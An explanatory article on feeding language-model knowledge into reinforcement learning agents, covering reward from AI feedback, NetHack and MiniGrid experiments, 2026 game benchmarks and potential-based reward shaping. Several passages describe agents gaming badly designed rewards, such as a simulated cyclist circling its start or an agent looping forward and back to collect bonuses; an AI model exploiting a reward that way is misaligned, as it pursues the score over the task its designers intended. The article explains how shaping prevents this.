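# Giving reinforcement learning agents background knowledge from large language models

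## What reinforcement learning agents lack and what language models can supply

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, observes what happens and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it learns to favour actions that earn more reward. The approach has had notable successes in games and robotics, but an agent normally starts with no knowledge of the world and has to discover facts that a person would already know. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn many such facts from their training text, and researchers have tried several ways of passing this knowledge to reinforcement learning agents.

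In a small puzzle that shows the difficulty, an agent on a grid must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green goal square. Farama's documentation for this environment, *Door Key*, lists seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens the door) and done. Drop and done have no use here, but the agent starts without that information. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), so a solution that uses half of the allowed steps receives 0.55. Any other outcome gives 0.

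Nobody tells the agent that keys open doors, and at first it picks actions more or less at random. Suppose the shortest solution takes 12 actions. The chance that 12 random picks from seven options produce exactly that sequence is 1 in 7¹², or about 1 in 14 billion. The real odds are better, because solutions with detours also count and an episode (one attempt, ending at the goal or the time limit) allows many more than 12 steps. Still, the agent has to pick up the key, open the door and reach the goal in that order, and if it finds the key but runs out of time, it receives a reward of 0, the same as if it had never found the key. A reward that arrives this rarely, often only when the task is completed, is called a sparse reward, and Farama says this is why classical algorithms struggle with the puzzle.

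### The basic terms

Researchers usually formalise such a problem as a Markov decision process. A *state* is the situation at one moment, which here means the positions of the agent, the key and the door, and whether the door is locked. An *action* is a move the agent can make, and a transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action. The *task reward* is the score the environment gives, as distinct from any reward that designers derive from a language model. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. It is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for every action.

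The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of its rewards over time. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, write the return as

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{k+1}$$

where r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 after the hundredth action adds about 0.37 to the return. With γ = 0.9 it adds about 0.00003, which leaves very little to show that picking up the key early on was a good idea.

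The standard training algorithm in this field is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between collecting experience with the current policy and making several passes over that experience to raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. It clips the training objective so that an update gains nothing by moving those probabilities far from their previous values.

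Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns only from the agent's own experience. If every episode ends with zero reward, no action looks better than any other. Researchers therefore most often add a language model to improve sample efficiency, so that the agent needs less interaction with the environment to reach a given performance.

### Where researchers test these agents

Most experiments use a few environments. The key-and-door puzzle belongs to MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds with walls, doors, keys, balls and boxes. The agent sees only part of the grid. *Rank the Episodes* (2021) explains that most MiniGrid environments generate a new room for every episode, so memorising a route does not help.

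*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. The agent chooses among 17 actions and earns 1 point the first time it unlocks each of 22 achievements in an episode. It also gains or loses a small amount of reward when its health rises or falls. Crafter's overall score gives extra weight to rarely unlocked achievements. In Hafner's original baselines, PPO scored 4.6% when limited to one million steps, and human experts scored 50.5%.

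NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 with more than 50 randomly generated levels. The research version, described in *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020), offers 93 actions, and a successful expert game usually lasts tens of thousands of turns. Agents that learn NetHack from scratch play it poorly, and *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark of language models on games, attributes this to the game's sparse reward, length and randomness.

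In simulated robot control, the agent sets continuous quantities, such as the forces at a robot's joints. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven such tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

### How knowledge gets into a language model

A language model is a neural network that estimates which words are likely in a given context. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it gives high probability to the words that actually occur in a very large body of text. The model can learn facts this way without anyone entering them by hand. For example, weights that reflect the link between locked doors and keys are better at predicting the next word in "The door was locked, so she went back for the", and many similar sentences push training in the same direction.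 The link ends up spread across the weights, with no single entry to look up, so the usual way to find out whether the model has learned it is to supply some text and examine the output.

Language models can acquire knowledge of games in the same way. Küttler and colleagues note that NetHack comes with a guidebook, and that its community has written a comprehensive wiki and many "spoilers", texts that give advice to players. A player can learn from these sources that greased armour stops a kraken from seizing and drowning the hero, while an agent without them would have to learn this by drowning many times. If a model's training text includes such pages, the model may retain some of their content in its weights. It may likewise retain the crafting rules of Minecraft, from which Crafter borrows. In Crafter, collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which in turn requires a table, a furnace,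 wood, coal and iron.

Language models learn general knowledge, but each environment has its own rules. In *Grounding Open-Domain Knowledge from LLMs to Real-World Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Yin, Qian and colleagues (2025) warn that what a model has learned from broad text often fits an interactive environment badly, leading to invented facts, overconfidence and brittle policies. Grounding closes this gap by connecting a language model's output to the states and actions of a particular environment. For example, "use the key" doesn't help an agent until the phrase is connected to the action "toggle" on the square in front of a locked door.

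Developers can adapt a model to a task in two ways, by prompting it or by fine-tuning it. A prompt can describe the room, list the legal actions and show a few worked examples, all without changing the model's weights. Prompts are easy to revise, but the model can draw only on what it has already learned and what the prompt states. Fine-tuning continues the training on new data, which changes the weights, so the effect persists without the prompt. It can teach the model what its actions do in a particular environment, but it requires training data and more computation.

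### Learning a reward from human preferences

Before researchers used language models to supply rewards, they learned rewards from people through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method suits tasks where good behaviour is easier to recognise than to define. Raters compare two stretches of behaviour and pick the better one, and researchers fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model is a learned function that scores a state or a stretch of behaviour, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to earn high scores from it. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on learned models of environments, credits this use of preferences to 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues.

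The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the scores of two stretches of behaviour, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

Suppose the agent picks up the key in A, which scores 1.2, and circles the room in B, which scores 0.2. Since e^1.2 is about 3.32 and e^0.2 is about 1.22, the reward model predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 3.32 ÷ (3.32 + 1.22), or about 73 times in 100 comparisons. This allows for some choices of B. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes observed preferences as a noisy reflection of underlying strengths.

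Fitting adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. In the example, the penalty (minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice) is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Repeated choices of B would therefore narrow the gap between the scores and then raise B's score above A's.

Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 0.73. This is harmless when the model is only compared with raters, but less so when an agent is trained on the scores. Adding 0.1 to the reward for every step doesn't change comparisons between stretches of equal length, but it can reward an agent for delaying a goal that ends the episode.

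When the policy is itself a language model, the last stage commonly includes a penalty for moving away from the model's starting behaviour. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the best policy under such a penalty:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi^{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\tau}$$

Here π^ref(y) is the probability of output y before this training, r̂(y) is its learned score, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. If two outputs start out equally likely and score 1.2 and 0.2, the higher-scoring one ends up with probability 0.73 at τ = 1 and 0.98 at τ = 0.25. A very unlikely output needs a very high score to become common. The model's prior knowledge and the reward's contribution are thus separate factors in the formula, and researchers can work on either.

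### Three places where the knowledge can enter

A language model can affect an agent through its reward, by suggesting actions and goals, or by acting as its policy. Surveys classify these roles slightly differently. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agent, planner and reward. Cao and colleagues list four roles: information processor, reward designer, decision-maker and generator.

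| Where knowledge enters | In the key-and-door puzzle | Schoepp and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | A bonus for picking up the key | Reward | Reward designer |
| Suggested actions and goals | "Fetch the key" as a first goal, or better odds for "pick up" when the key is in front | Planner for goals; agent, without fine-tuning, for actions | Decision-maker that guides actions; generator for some sequences of sub-goals |
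| Policy weights | The language model reads a description of the room and chooses each action, and fine-tuning adjusts its weights | Agent, with fine-tuning | Decision-maker that takes actions |

With the reward route, the model may write a reward function as program code, score situations directly, or supply preferences in place of human raters. The agent still has to discover how to earn the reward, and a careless bonus can mislead it. For example, an agent rewarded for standing next to the key may learn to stay there. Potential-based shaping adds bonuses in a way that, under stated conditions, leaves the best policy unchanged. Suggestions influence what the agent tries before it earns any reward. If the model proposes "fetch the key", the agent reaches the key sooner, but a wrong proposal wastes time. On the third route the language model is itself the agent, so an error in its knowledge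 becomes an error in behaviour unless experience corrects it.

Two of the roles that Cao and colleagues describe, the information processor and the generator, fall partly outside this scheme. An information processor turns observations or instructions into a form that is easier to learn from, for instance by translating people's different phrasings of a request into one fixed task language. A generator produces imagined experience for the agent to train on, or explanations of the agent's behaviour for people to read. Yin and colleagues instead divide methods into training-free and fine-tuned grounding, according to whether the language model's weights change. Models in the same role can fall into either category; one that supplies rewards, for example, may be used unchanged or trained for the purpose.

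### Two different gains

Researchers claim that these methods make agents behave more as people intend, and that they help agents reason better or generalise better, which means coping with situations they did not encounter in training.

An agent can have either quality without the other. Suppose the building's owner wants the agent to relock the door behind it. The task reward does not cover this, so an agent could generalise very well, solving every new layout at top speed, and still ignore the owner's wish. Another agent might reliably relock the door in the small grid where it trained but get lost in a larger one. In NetHack, too, a high score is different from winning the game. Küttler and colleagues note that expert players can win while keeping their in-game score as low as possible.

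The claims also need different evidence. To test generalisation, researchers hold back some environments during training and try the agent on them afterwards. Under the NetHack protocol, they report average performance over 1,000 episodes in dungeons the agent has never seen. To test whether the agent does what people intended, they have to establish what people wanted independently of the reward that trained it. Faster learning does not show either, since an agent may reach the same behaviour in fewer steps.

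The survey by Schoepp and colleagues tabulates 34 methods and marks the measures on which each brought an improvement. By a count of those entries, 15 methods improved generalisation and seven improved alignment with humans. The only two that improved both were Eureka, in which the language model GPT-4 writes reward functions, and MineCLIP, which scores how well video of Minecraft play matches a written goal. Six of the seven methods that improved alignment use the model to provide rewards, and none of the 13 methods that use it as the agent has an entry for alignment. A missing entry may only mean that nobody took the measurement, so the count is not evidence that fine-tuned agents ignore human intent. But most of the evidence for better generalisation comes from different experiments than the evidence for better alignment.

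## Testing what the model knows and choosing where its knowledge enters

A few dozen queries are enough to test whether a language model has useful knowledge of an environment, so it makes sense to run them before training an agent. The designer asks the model to describe the environment, rank events that are plainly good or bad, and then predict what an action will do. Prediction is the hardest of these tasks. A model that fails at it may still judge events well, but it is poorly suited to choosing actions.

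### Checking the model before training

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained a NetHack agent on a reward learned from a language model's preferences. They first asked two models about NetHack and the player's goal. FLAN-T5 XXL described NetHack as a first-person shooter. Llama 2 70B gave the release year, the randomly generated dungeon, permanent death and the player's goal of retrieving the Amulet of Yendor. The FLAN-T5 answer is enough to rule that model out. The Llama answer is weaker evidence in that model's favour, since a model could have learned an encyclopaedia entry about NetHack without learning what the game's messages mean.

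Ranking tests this more directly. The designer pairs a good event with a bad or empty one, asks the model which shows more progress, and adds some pairs that have no right answer. Llama 2 sensibly chose a message about a staircase and an orcish helm over "It's solid stone", and declined to choose between "It's solid stone" and a blank message. But its explanations contained errors. It took "There is a staircase up here" as a chance to go down, although in NetHack the message means stairs leading up. It also took "It's solid stone" as a description of the floor, when the game shows that message to a player who bumps into a wall. Designers benefit from reading the explanations as well as checking the choices, because faulty reasoning that gives the right answer on one pair can give the wrong answer on another.

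Ranking many messages reveals biases that comparing a few pairs would miss. Klissarov and colleagues fitted a reward to Llama's preferences, then used it to rank a held-out set of NetHack messages. Messages about opening a door, moving a boulder, descending the stairs and killing a newt ranked near the top, while those about kicking the kitten and collapsing under a heavy load ranked near the bottom. But "It's a wall" also ranked high, and the researchers noticed a general bias towards longer messages.

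The prediction check comes from *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024), which used two multiple-choice probes. In the first, the model is given the current observation and an action, and must pick the true next observation over a random one. In the second, it is given two successive observations and must pick the action that led from one to the other. Random guessing scores 50% on both. In the key-and-door puzzle, a model that doesn't associate "toggle" with opening a door could fail the second probe.

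The model did relatively poorly on both probes. When asked to write out the next observation in full, it was right 65% of the time on a set of web tasks, 28% on the word game Wordle and 0% on NetHack.

If a model fails because the rules are unfamiliar, the designer may only need to add them to the prompt. Klissarov and colleagues made a variant of Wordle, called Eldrow, in which the colours that mark right and wrong letters have different meanings. At first, the model's judgements of Eldrow positions had little relation to how good the positions were. The researchers then measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as unsure of each next token (a word or part of a word) as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. The model's perplexity was 6.97 on a description of the new rules and 5.06 on one of the ordinary rules.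 Because this gap was small, the researchers tried hints in the prompt before more demanding methods, and the hints restored the quality of the judgements.

### Why captions are needed

All of these checks work only if the model can read what happens in the environment. A text-only model cannot directly use a screen of pixels or a list of joint angles, so it needs a caption, a short text that describes a state or event. NetHack already shows a text message on about 10% to 20% of its screens, and Motif used those messages as captions. In other environments, the designer has to write code that produces captions or use a model that accepts images.

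A caption for judging can be much less detailed than a description for acting. A model can prefer "You find a hidden door" to an empty message without the map, the agent's health or the list of legal commands, though it would need most of these to choose the next command. But the judging model cannot use anything the caption leaves out. Llama 2's response to a blank message and "It's solid stone" gave no preference, and listed surroundings, inventory and dungeon level as what matters for progress. The captions usually mention none of these. Between 5% and 10% of Motif's pairs were two identical messages, often both blank, which gave the reward model no information about what to prefer.

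### Acting directly or supplying the reward

The prediction probes were part of a larger experiment, in which Klissarov and colleagues asked whether a language model is more useful choosing the actions or supplying the reward. They used four domains:

- **MiniWob-Hard:** five small web tasks, among them tic-tac-toe and ticking checkboxes. The agent reads the page's HTML and clicks or types.
- **Wordle:** the agent guesses a hidden word, here from a list of 200, and gets coloured hints after each guess.
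- **NetHack**, with its long games and partly hidden map.
- **MetaWorld:** a simulated robot arm opens a drawer, gets a ball into a goal or sweeps an object into a hole. The agent works from camera images and controls continuous movements.

OpenAI's GPT-4o chose actions directly, helped by prompting with step-by-step reasoning, worked examples and rounds of self-criticism. The rewards came from smaller open models, Llama 3 for text and PaliGemma for images. A separate agent then learned from those rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning, without seeing the task reward. All results are averages over ten runs.

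They derived the reward in four ways:

- **Direct scalar:** the model reads an observation and gives it a number from 0 to 5 for progress.
- **AI feedback:** the model compares two observations and prefers one or neither, in place of a human rater. The researchers fit a reward model to these preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula.
- **Reward as code:** the model writes a program that computes the reward from variables describing the state, as in Eureka.
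- **Embedding similarity:** an encoder turns the observation and a written goal into two vectors, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Only AI feedback produced a usable reward in every domain. Direct scores did nearly as well on the short web tasks but fell well behind in NetHack. Embedding similarity did worst overall. The performance of code depended heavily on whether the program had meaningful variables to read.

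The experiment does not isolate the cause, but AI feedback probably requires the least of the four routes. To give useful scores, a model has to apply one scale consistently across thousands of separate queries. Even then, many different events will get the same number on a scale of 0 to 5. With AI feedback, the model only has to put the events it compares in order, and fitting a reward model to many comparisons produces a finer scale and averages out some of the mistakes. Embedding similarity measures resemblance, and "You find a hidden door" doesn't much resemble a description of winning NetHack, even though finding one helps. Code needs variables that camera images don't provide.

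Reward code can do as well as direct feedback on images if more information is provided. On MetaWorld, PaliGemma's feedback on images led to 72% success. GPT-4o's reward code for the same images led to 0% success, but this rose to 79% when the prompt included an expert demonstration. Using the robot's own measurements instead of images, GPT-4o's code reached 5% without background knowledge of the environment and 76% with it. Llama 3 70B's code reached only 10% even with that knowledge. The results for code thus depended strongly on which model wrote it, and a newer model might well change the ranking.

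When GPT-4o chose actions directly, it matched AI feedback on the web tasks but did poorly everywhere else. The Motif researchers had also tried letting a language model play NetHack and saw no progress, although they said much more work on the prompt might have helped. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o acted badly because it did not understand what its actions would do, which fits the probe results, though they add that the Wordle results point to further causes. This explanation also accounts for how a weaker model could be useful as a judge, because the judge needs to know that an open door is good, while the learning agent finds out for itself which command opens it.

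The agents trained on AI feedback practised in the environment, while GPT-4o's weights stayed fixed. The results therefore show which arrangement produced the better agent in 2024, but they don't show that Llama 3 knew more about NetHack than GPT-4o did.

### Why these rewards are easy to learn from

When rewards are sparse, an agent that finally succeeds has to work out which of its many earlier actions contributed, which is called the credit assignment problem. Klissarov and colleagues studied this in a version of the key-and-door puzzle. Their reward model gave high scores when the agent picked up the key and opened the door, though nobody had programmed it to do so. An agent trained on these scores reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps needed by an agent that received only a reward of 1 at the goal.

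They then compared the reward with *value functions*. The value of a state is the discounted return that an agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows a given policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{k+1} \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

Suppose the key-and-door puzzle gives a reward of 1 at the goal, and γ = 0.99. For a competent agent, a state 12 actions from the goal is worth about 0.90, and a state three actions away is worth about 0.98. For an untrained agent, almost every state is worth close to 0, because the agent almost never reaches the goal. An agent's value function therefore becomes more informative as the agent improves.

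In three domains, the reward from AI feedback correlated better with value functions from late in training than with early ones, and better than the environment's own reward did. For Wordle, the researchers coded a near-optimal player and estimated its value function from many games. The reward from AI feedback matched that value function almost perfectly. In effect, the language model had scored positions by how well a good player would do from there, before any agent had learned to play.

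A reward with this property shortens the distance over which the agent has to plan. The paper explains this through heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, which replaces the original reward r and discount γ with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')], \qquad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\gamma$$

Here h(s′) is a guess at the value of the next state, which a language model can supply, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the guess drops out, leaving the original problem. At λ = 0 the agent looks one step ahead and relies on the guess for everything later. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.5, the new discount is 0.495, so the tenth action's reward gets about 0.2% of its full weight, down from 91%. The agent has less to work out, but any error in h carries over into what it learns.

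Errors in h can also grow during training, because the agent reaches situations that the original comparisons did not cover. Klissarov and colleagues saw this in NetHack. Motif had kept its agent exploring by dividing the reward for a message by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in that episode. In the later work, the researchers tried to get the same effect through the prompt, by showing the model pairs of observation sequences and asking it to disfavour repetition. This performed about as well as counting when they kept collecting preferences while the agent learned and let the reward depend on recent history, but performance collapsed if either was missing.

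### How language models play in 2026

The finding that language models act poorly comes from GPT-4o in 2024. More recent results are available from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the program that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions, and the Standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. With that harness, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions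 than the median human player on 96% of levels.

These percentages reflect how many actions the agent takes compared with a person, not the share of games it wins. Each level is scored by dividing the human action count by the agent's and squaring the result, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for that level. An agent that takes fewer actions than a person can earn only a small bonus.

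Part of the rise comes from the harness. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models coding tools and a complete, code-searchable log of their own play. With these, Opus 4.6, which had scored 0.50% at launch, reached 42.4% on the benchmark's public games. The two figures come from different sets of games, but the gap is too large to ignore. GPT-4o may likewise have had more ability to act in 2024 than its prompts brought out.

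Progress in NetHack has been slower. The standard measure, progression, converts the deepest dungeon level and highest experience level an agent reaches into the share of human games won from that point. Fox and colleagues report that the best episode on the public leaderboard scored 20.61%, from five attempts by GPT-6 Astra. Their own agent, built on GPT-5.6, reached 25.7% in its best first episode. When it played five episodes in a row and kept its log, the best run reached 40.8%, and the best episode in each run averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% without the log. All five episodes took place in the same dungeon, so some of this gain comes from knowing the map. Still, each game involves thousands of decisions, and the Motif researchers' attempt at direct play in 2023 made no progress.

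So poor play is no longer a general reason to avoid letting a language model choose actions directly. In a turn-based environment that can be described in text, a leading model may play well without training on that environment. The remaining concerns are cost, speed and low-level control.

*Cost.* Fox and colleagues spent $1,500 on one pass through the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games with Anthropic's Fable 5, at up to 2,000 actions per game, or at least 3 cents per action. At that price, a billion steps would cost $30 million. A NetHack agent in the Motif experiments trained with PPO at about 20,000 frames per second on 20 processor cores and one graphics card, so a billion steps would take it about 14 hours. A model that already plays well doesn't need a billion steps of practice, and it may be cheaper for a few hundred episodes. The cost per action matters when an agent has to take a great many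 actions, or when a designer is considering querying the model at every training step. Motif's 500,000 comparisons were a one-time expense because a small network supplied the reward afterwards.

Where the model's knowledge should enter depends partly on how quickly the agent must act. NetHack and ARC-AGI-3 don't advance until the agent moves, so the model can reason for as long as it needs. A robot arm that has to correct its grip several times a second can't wait for that reasoning, but a small trained policy can respond in time.

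*Low-level control.* Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, had 14 language models play NetHack in two ways, with single game commands and with 78 ready-made skills such as "explore" and "fight", each a short program that issues many commands. Average progression was 0.69% with commands and 1.98% with skills, while the cost per episode fell from $4.35 to $0.59. GPT-5, the strongest model, reached the fourth dungeon level in 3% of episodes with commands and in 84% with skills. Its knowledge of NetHack was the same in both cases, so much of the difficulty lay in turning decisions into long strings of keystrokes. However, none of the 78 skills could drop gold, which a guard in a vault demands. In another version of the interface that also allowed single commands, GPT-5 used them to get out. GPT-6 Astra was not tested and may handle commands better. Neither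 game provides much evidence about continuous control of a robot's joints, where there are no commands to name.

### Choosing a route

Where to use the language model usually depends most on the action space. If actions are continuous or must be chosen quickly, the model should help define the reward or set goals for a faster policy. If there are only a few named actions and the agent has time to wait for the model, it can also suggest actions or choose them itself.

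The choice then depends on what information the designer can give the model. If reliable state variables are available, code is the better option because it takes few queries to write and very little compute to run. If only captions or images are available, the evidence from 2024 suggests that AI feedback is safer. If the pre-tests show that a model ranks events sensibly but cannot predict the next state, the designer should use it to judge rather than to act, unless it can be fine-tuned.

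| Route | Observations | Action space | Query budget | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | Captions or images | Any, including continuous | Large, mostly before training; more if the preferences have to keep up with the agent | Not needed |
| Direct scalar reward | Captions or images; best in short, simple tasks | Any | One query per state scored | Not needed |
| Reward as code | State variables that a program can read | Any | Small: a few drafts of the program | Not needed |
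| Embedding similarity | Text or images that resemble a written goal | Any | One cheap encoder pass per observation | Only to the encoder |
| Suggested actions and goals | A text description of the situation | Named actions, or goals that a lower-level policy can pursue | One query per suggestion; answers can be stored and reused | Not needed for goals; action priors need the model's probabilities |
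| Direct play without training | A full text description, with a record of past play | Named actions or ready-made skills, with time to wait | One query per move or batch of moves, for as long as the agent runs | Not needed |
| Fine-tuned language model as policy | Text, or images if the model accepts them | Actions that the model can output as tokens | Very large, so the model has to run on the designer's own hardware | Full |

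## Adding the model's advice to the reward without changing the best policy

A language model's score for a situation can speed up learning, but adding the score directly to the reward may change what the agent learns to do. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a row of four positions leading to a goal that gives a reward of 100, where each move between positions gives a reward of −1. If a move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward and a move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can collect reward for ever by repeating them.

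Advice from a language model carries the same risk. In *Reward Guidance for Reinforcement Learning Tasks Based on Large Language Models* (2024), Deng, Qiu and colleagues had a model judge each action and added +1, 0 or −1 to the task reward. They report faster learning than their baselines, but the method doesn't limit how much reward an agent can collect from approved actions. In the key-and-door puzzle, the reward for reaching the goal is less than 1, so an agent could earn more from a few approved actions than from finishing.

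*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced potential-based shaping, which removes this risk by rewarding changes in a score instead of the score itself.

### The formula and its proof

The designer chooses a function φ, the potential, that gives every state a score. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\varphi(s') - \varphi(s)$$

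where γ is the discount factor of the task. In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and there is no discounting. A move forward now earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a move back earns −1 − 3 = −4. The round trip costs 2, exactly as it did before anyone added a bonus.

The proof adds up the shaping rewards over an episode with T actions, which passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. With discounting, the sum is

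$$[\gamma\varphi(s_1) - \varphi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\varphi(s_2) - \gamma\varphi(s_1)] + \dots + [\gamma^T\varphi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\varphi(s_{T-1})]$$

The potential of every state between the start and the end appears twice, with the same power of γ and opposite signs, so these terms cancel. Only the two ends remain. If G is the discounted return from the task reward alone and G′ is the return with shaping, then

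$$G' = G - \varphi(s_0) + \gamma^T\varphi(s_T)$$

In a task that never ends, the last term goes to zero as T grows, as long as γ is below 1 and φ is bounded. That leaves G′ = G − φ(s₀). The agent does not choose its starting state, so φ(s₀) is the same for every policy and the ranking of policies does not change.

The same calculation from any state gives V′(s) = V(s) − φ(s) for the value function of every policy. Klassen points out that shaping therefore also preserves near-optimal policies. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best return without shaping also falls 0.05 short with it.

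Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any change that does not have this form can make a worse policy look best in some environment. Other bonuses may still be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer can't guarantee that without knowing more about it.

### The key-and-door puzzle with shaping

Suppose γ = 0.99, and φ is 0 while the agent has no key, 0.3 while it holds the key, 0.6 once the door is open and 0 when the episode ends. Picking up the key adds a reward of 0.99 × 0.3 − 0 = 0.297. If the agent drops the key on its next action, that adds a reward of 0.99 × 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. The second reward comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.99 × (−0.3) = −0.297, and the two rewards cancel.

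Waiting before dropping the key doesn't help. Each step spent holding it earns 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.003, and these small losses exactly offset the heavier discount on the final −0.3.

In a successful episode of 12 actions, the agent might pick up the key with its fourth action, open the door with its eighth and reach the goal with its last:

| Actions | Shaping reward for each | Discounted contribution |
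|---|---|---|
| 1–3: walk to the key | 0 | 0 |
| 4: pick up the key | 0.297 | 0.288 |
| 5–7: walk to the door | −0.003 | −0.009 |
| 8: open the door | 0.294 | 0.274 |
| 9–11: walk to the goal | −0.006 | −0.016 |
| 12: reach the goal | −0.6 | −0.537 |
| Total | | 0 |

The agent gains nothing overall from the shaping, but eight steps before it reaches the goal, it gets a reward for the key. An agent that has never reached the goal can still learn from that reward.

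### Why the potential must be zero at the end

The proof uses an infinite sum, but episodes in games end. After T actions, the term γ^T φ(s_T) remains, and its size depends on where the agent finished. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a counterexample with two goals. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Ignoring the discount, an agent that starts in a state with potential 0 receives a total of 1,000 for reaching the first goal and only 110 for reaching the second, even though the second has the higher original reward. Setting φ to 0 at every goal removes the problem.

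Müller and Kudenko (2025) write in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that φ must also be 0 when an episode ends because time runs out. Suppose the key-and-door puzzle has a limit of 100 steps, and a slow agent has opened the door and could reach the goal on its 99th action. It would earn a task reward of 1 − 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.11, but lose its potential of 0.6 when the episode ends. If φ stays at 0.6 when time runs out, the agent does better by standing still in front of the goal. If φ drops to 0 at the time limit too, the agent loses the same 0.6 by waiting, so reaching the goal is again the better choice.

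### What the guarantee leaves open

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy for the task reward unchanged, so it cannot correct faults in that reward. If the task reward ignores whether the agent relocks the door, a potential that favours locked doors cannot make relocking part of the best policy. Designers can use shaping to speed up learning, but they have to change the task to add a goal that the task reward leaves out.

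The guarantee also doesn't cover how long learning takes. Some algorithms store Q-values, which are estimates of the return that follows a given action in a given state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for several of these algorithms, an agent shaped with a fixed potential φ makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial Q-values are higher by φ. A good potential therefore gives the agent a head start, but the agent has to unlearn the errors in a bad one. If training stops before it has done so, the agent may behave differently from one trained without shaping, even though the best policy is the same for both. PPO has no table of Q-values to initialise, so the equivalence is only a guide there, but PPO agents also stop training after a fixed number of steps and may never reach the best policy.

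Even a perfect potential can fail to help if the agent's Q-values start too high or too low. Müller and Kudenko set φ to the true value of each state under the best policy in a 25-by-25 grid world, so the best action in any state earns a shaped reward of 0 and every other action earns less. An agent whose Q-values started at 0 learned quickly, but agents whose Q-values started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. Starting at 1 makes every untried action look better than the best action really is, so the agent has to test them all, often repeatedly. Starting at −1 makes a mediocre action that the agent happens to try first look better than a good one it hasn't tried.

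Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to φ in all non-terminal states to correct such mismatches. This usually helped, but in a grid world with a reward of −1 per step, it produced a large positive reward whenever an episode ended, even through a timeout. In some runs the agent learned very quickly, while in others it kept returning to places where earlier episodes had timed out.

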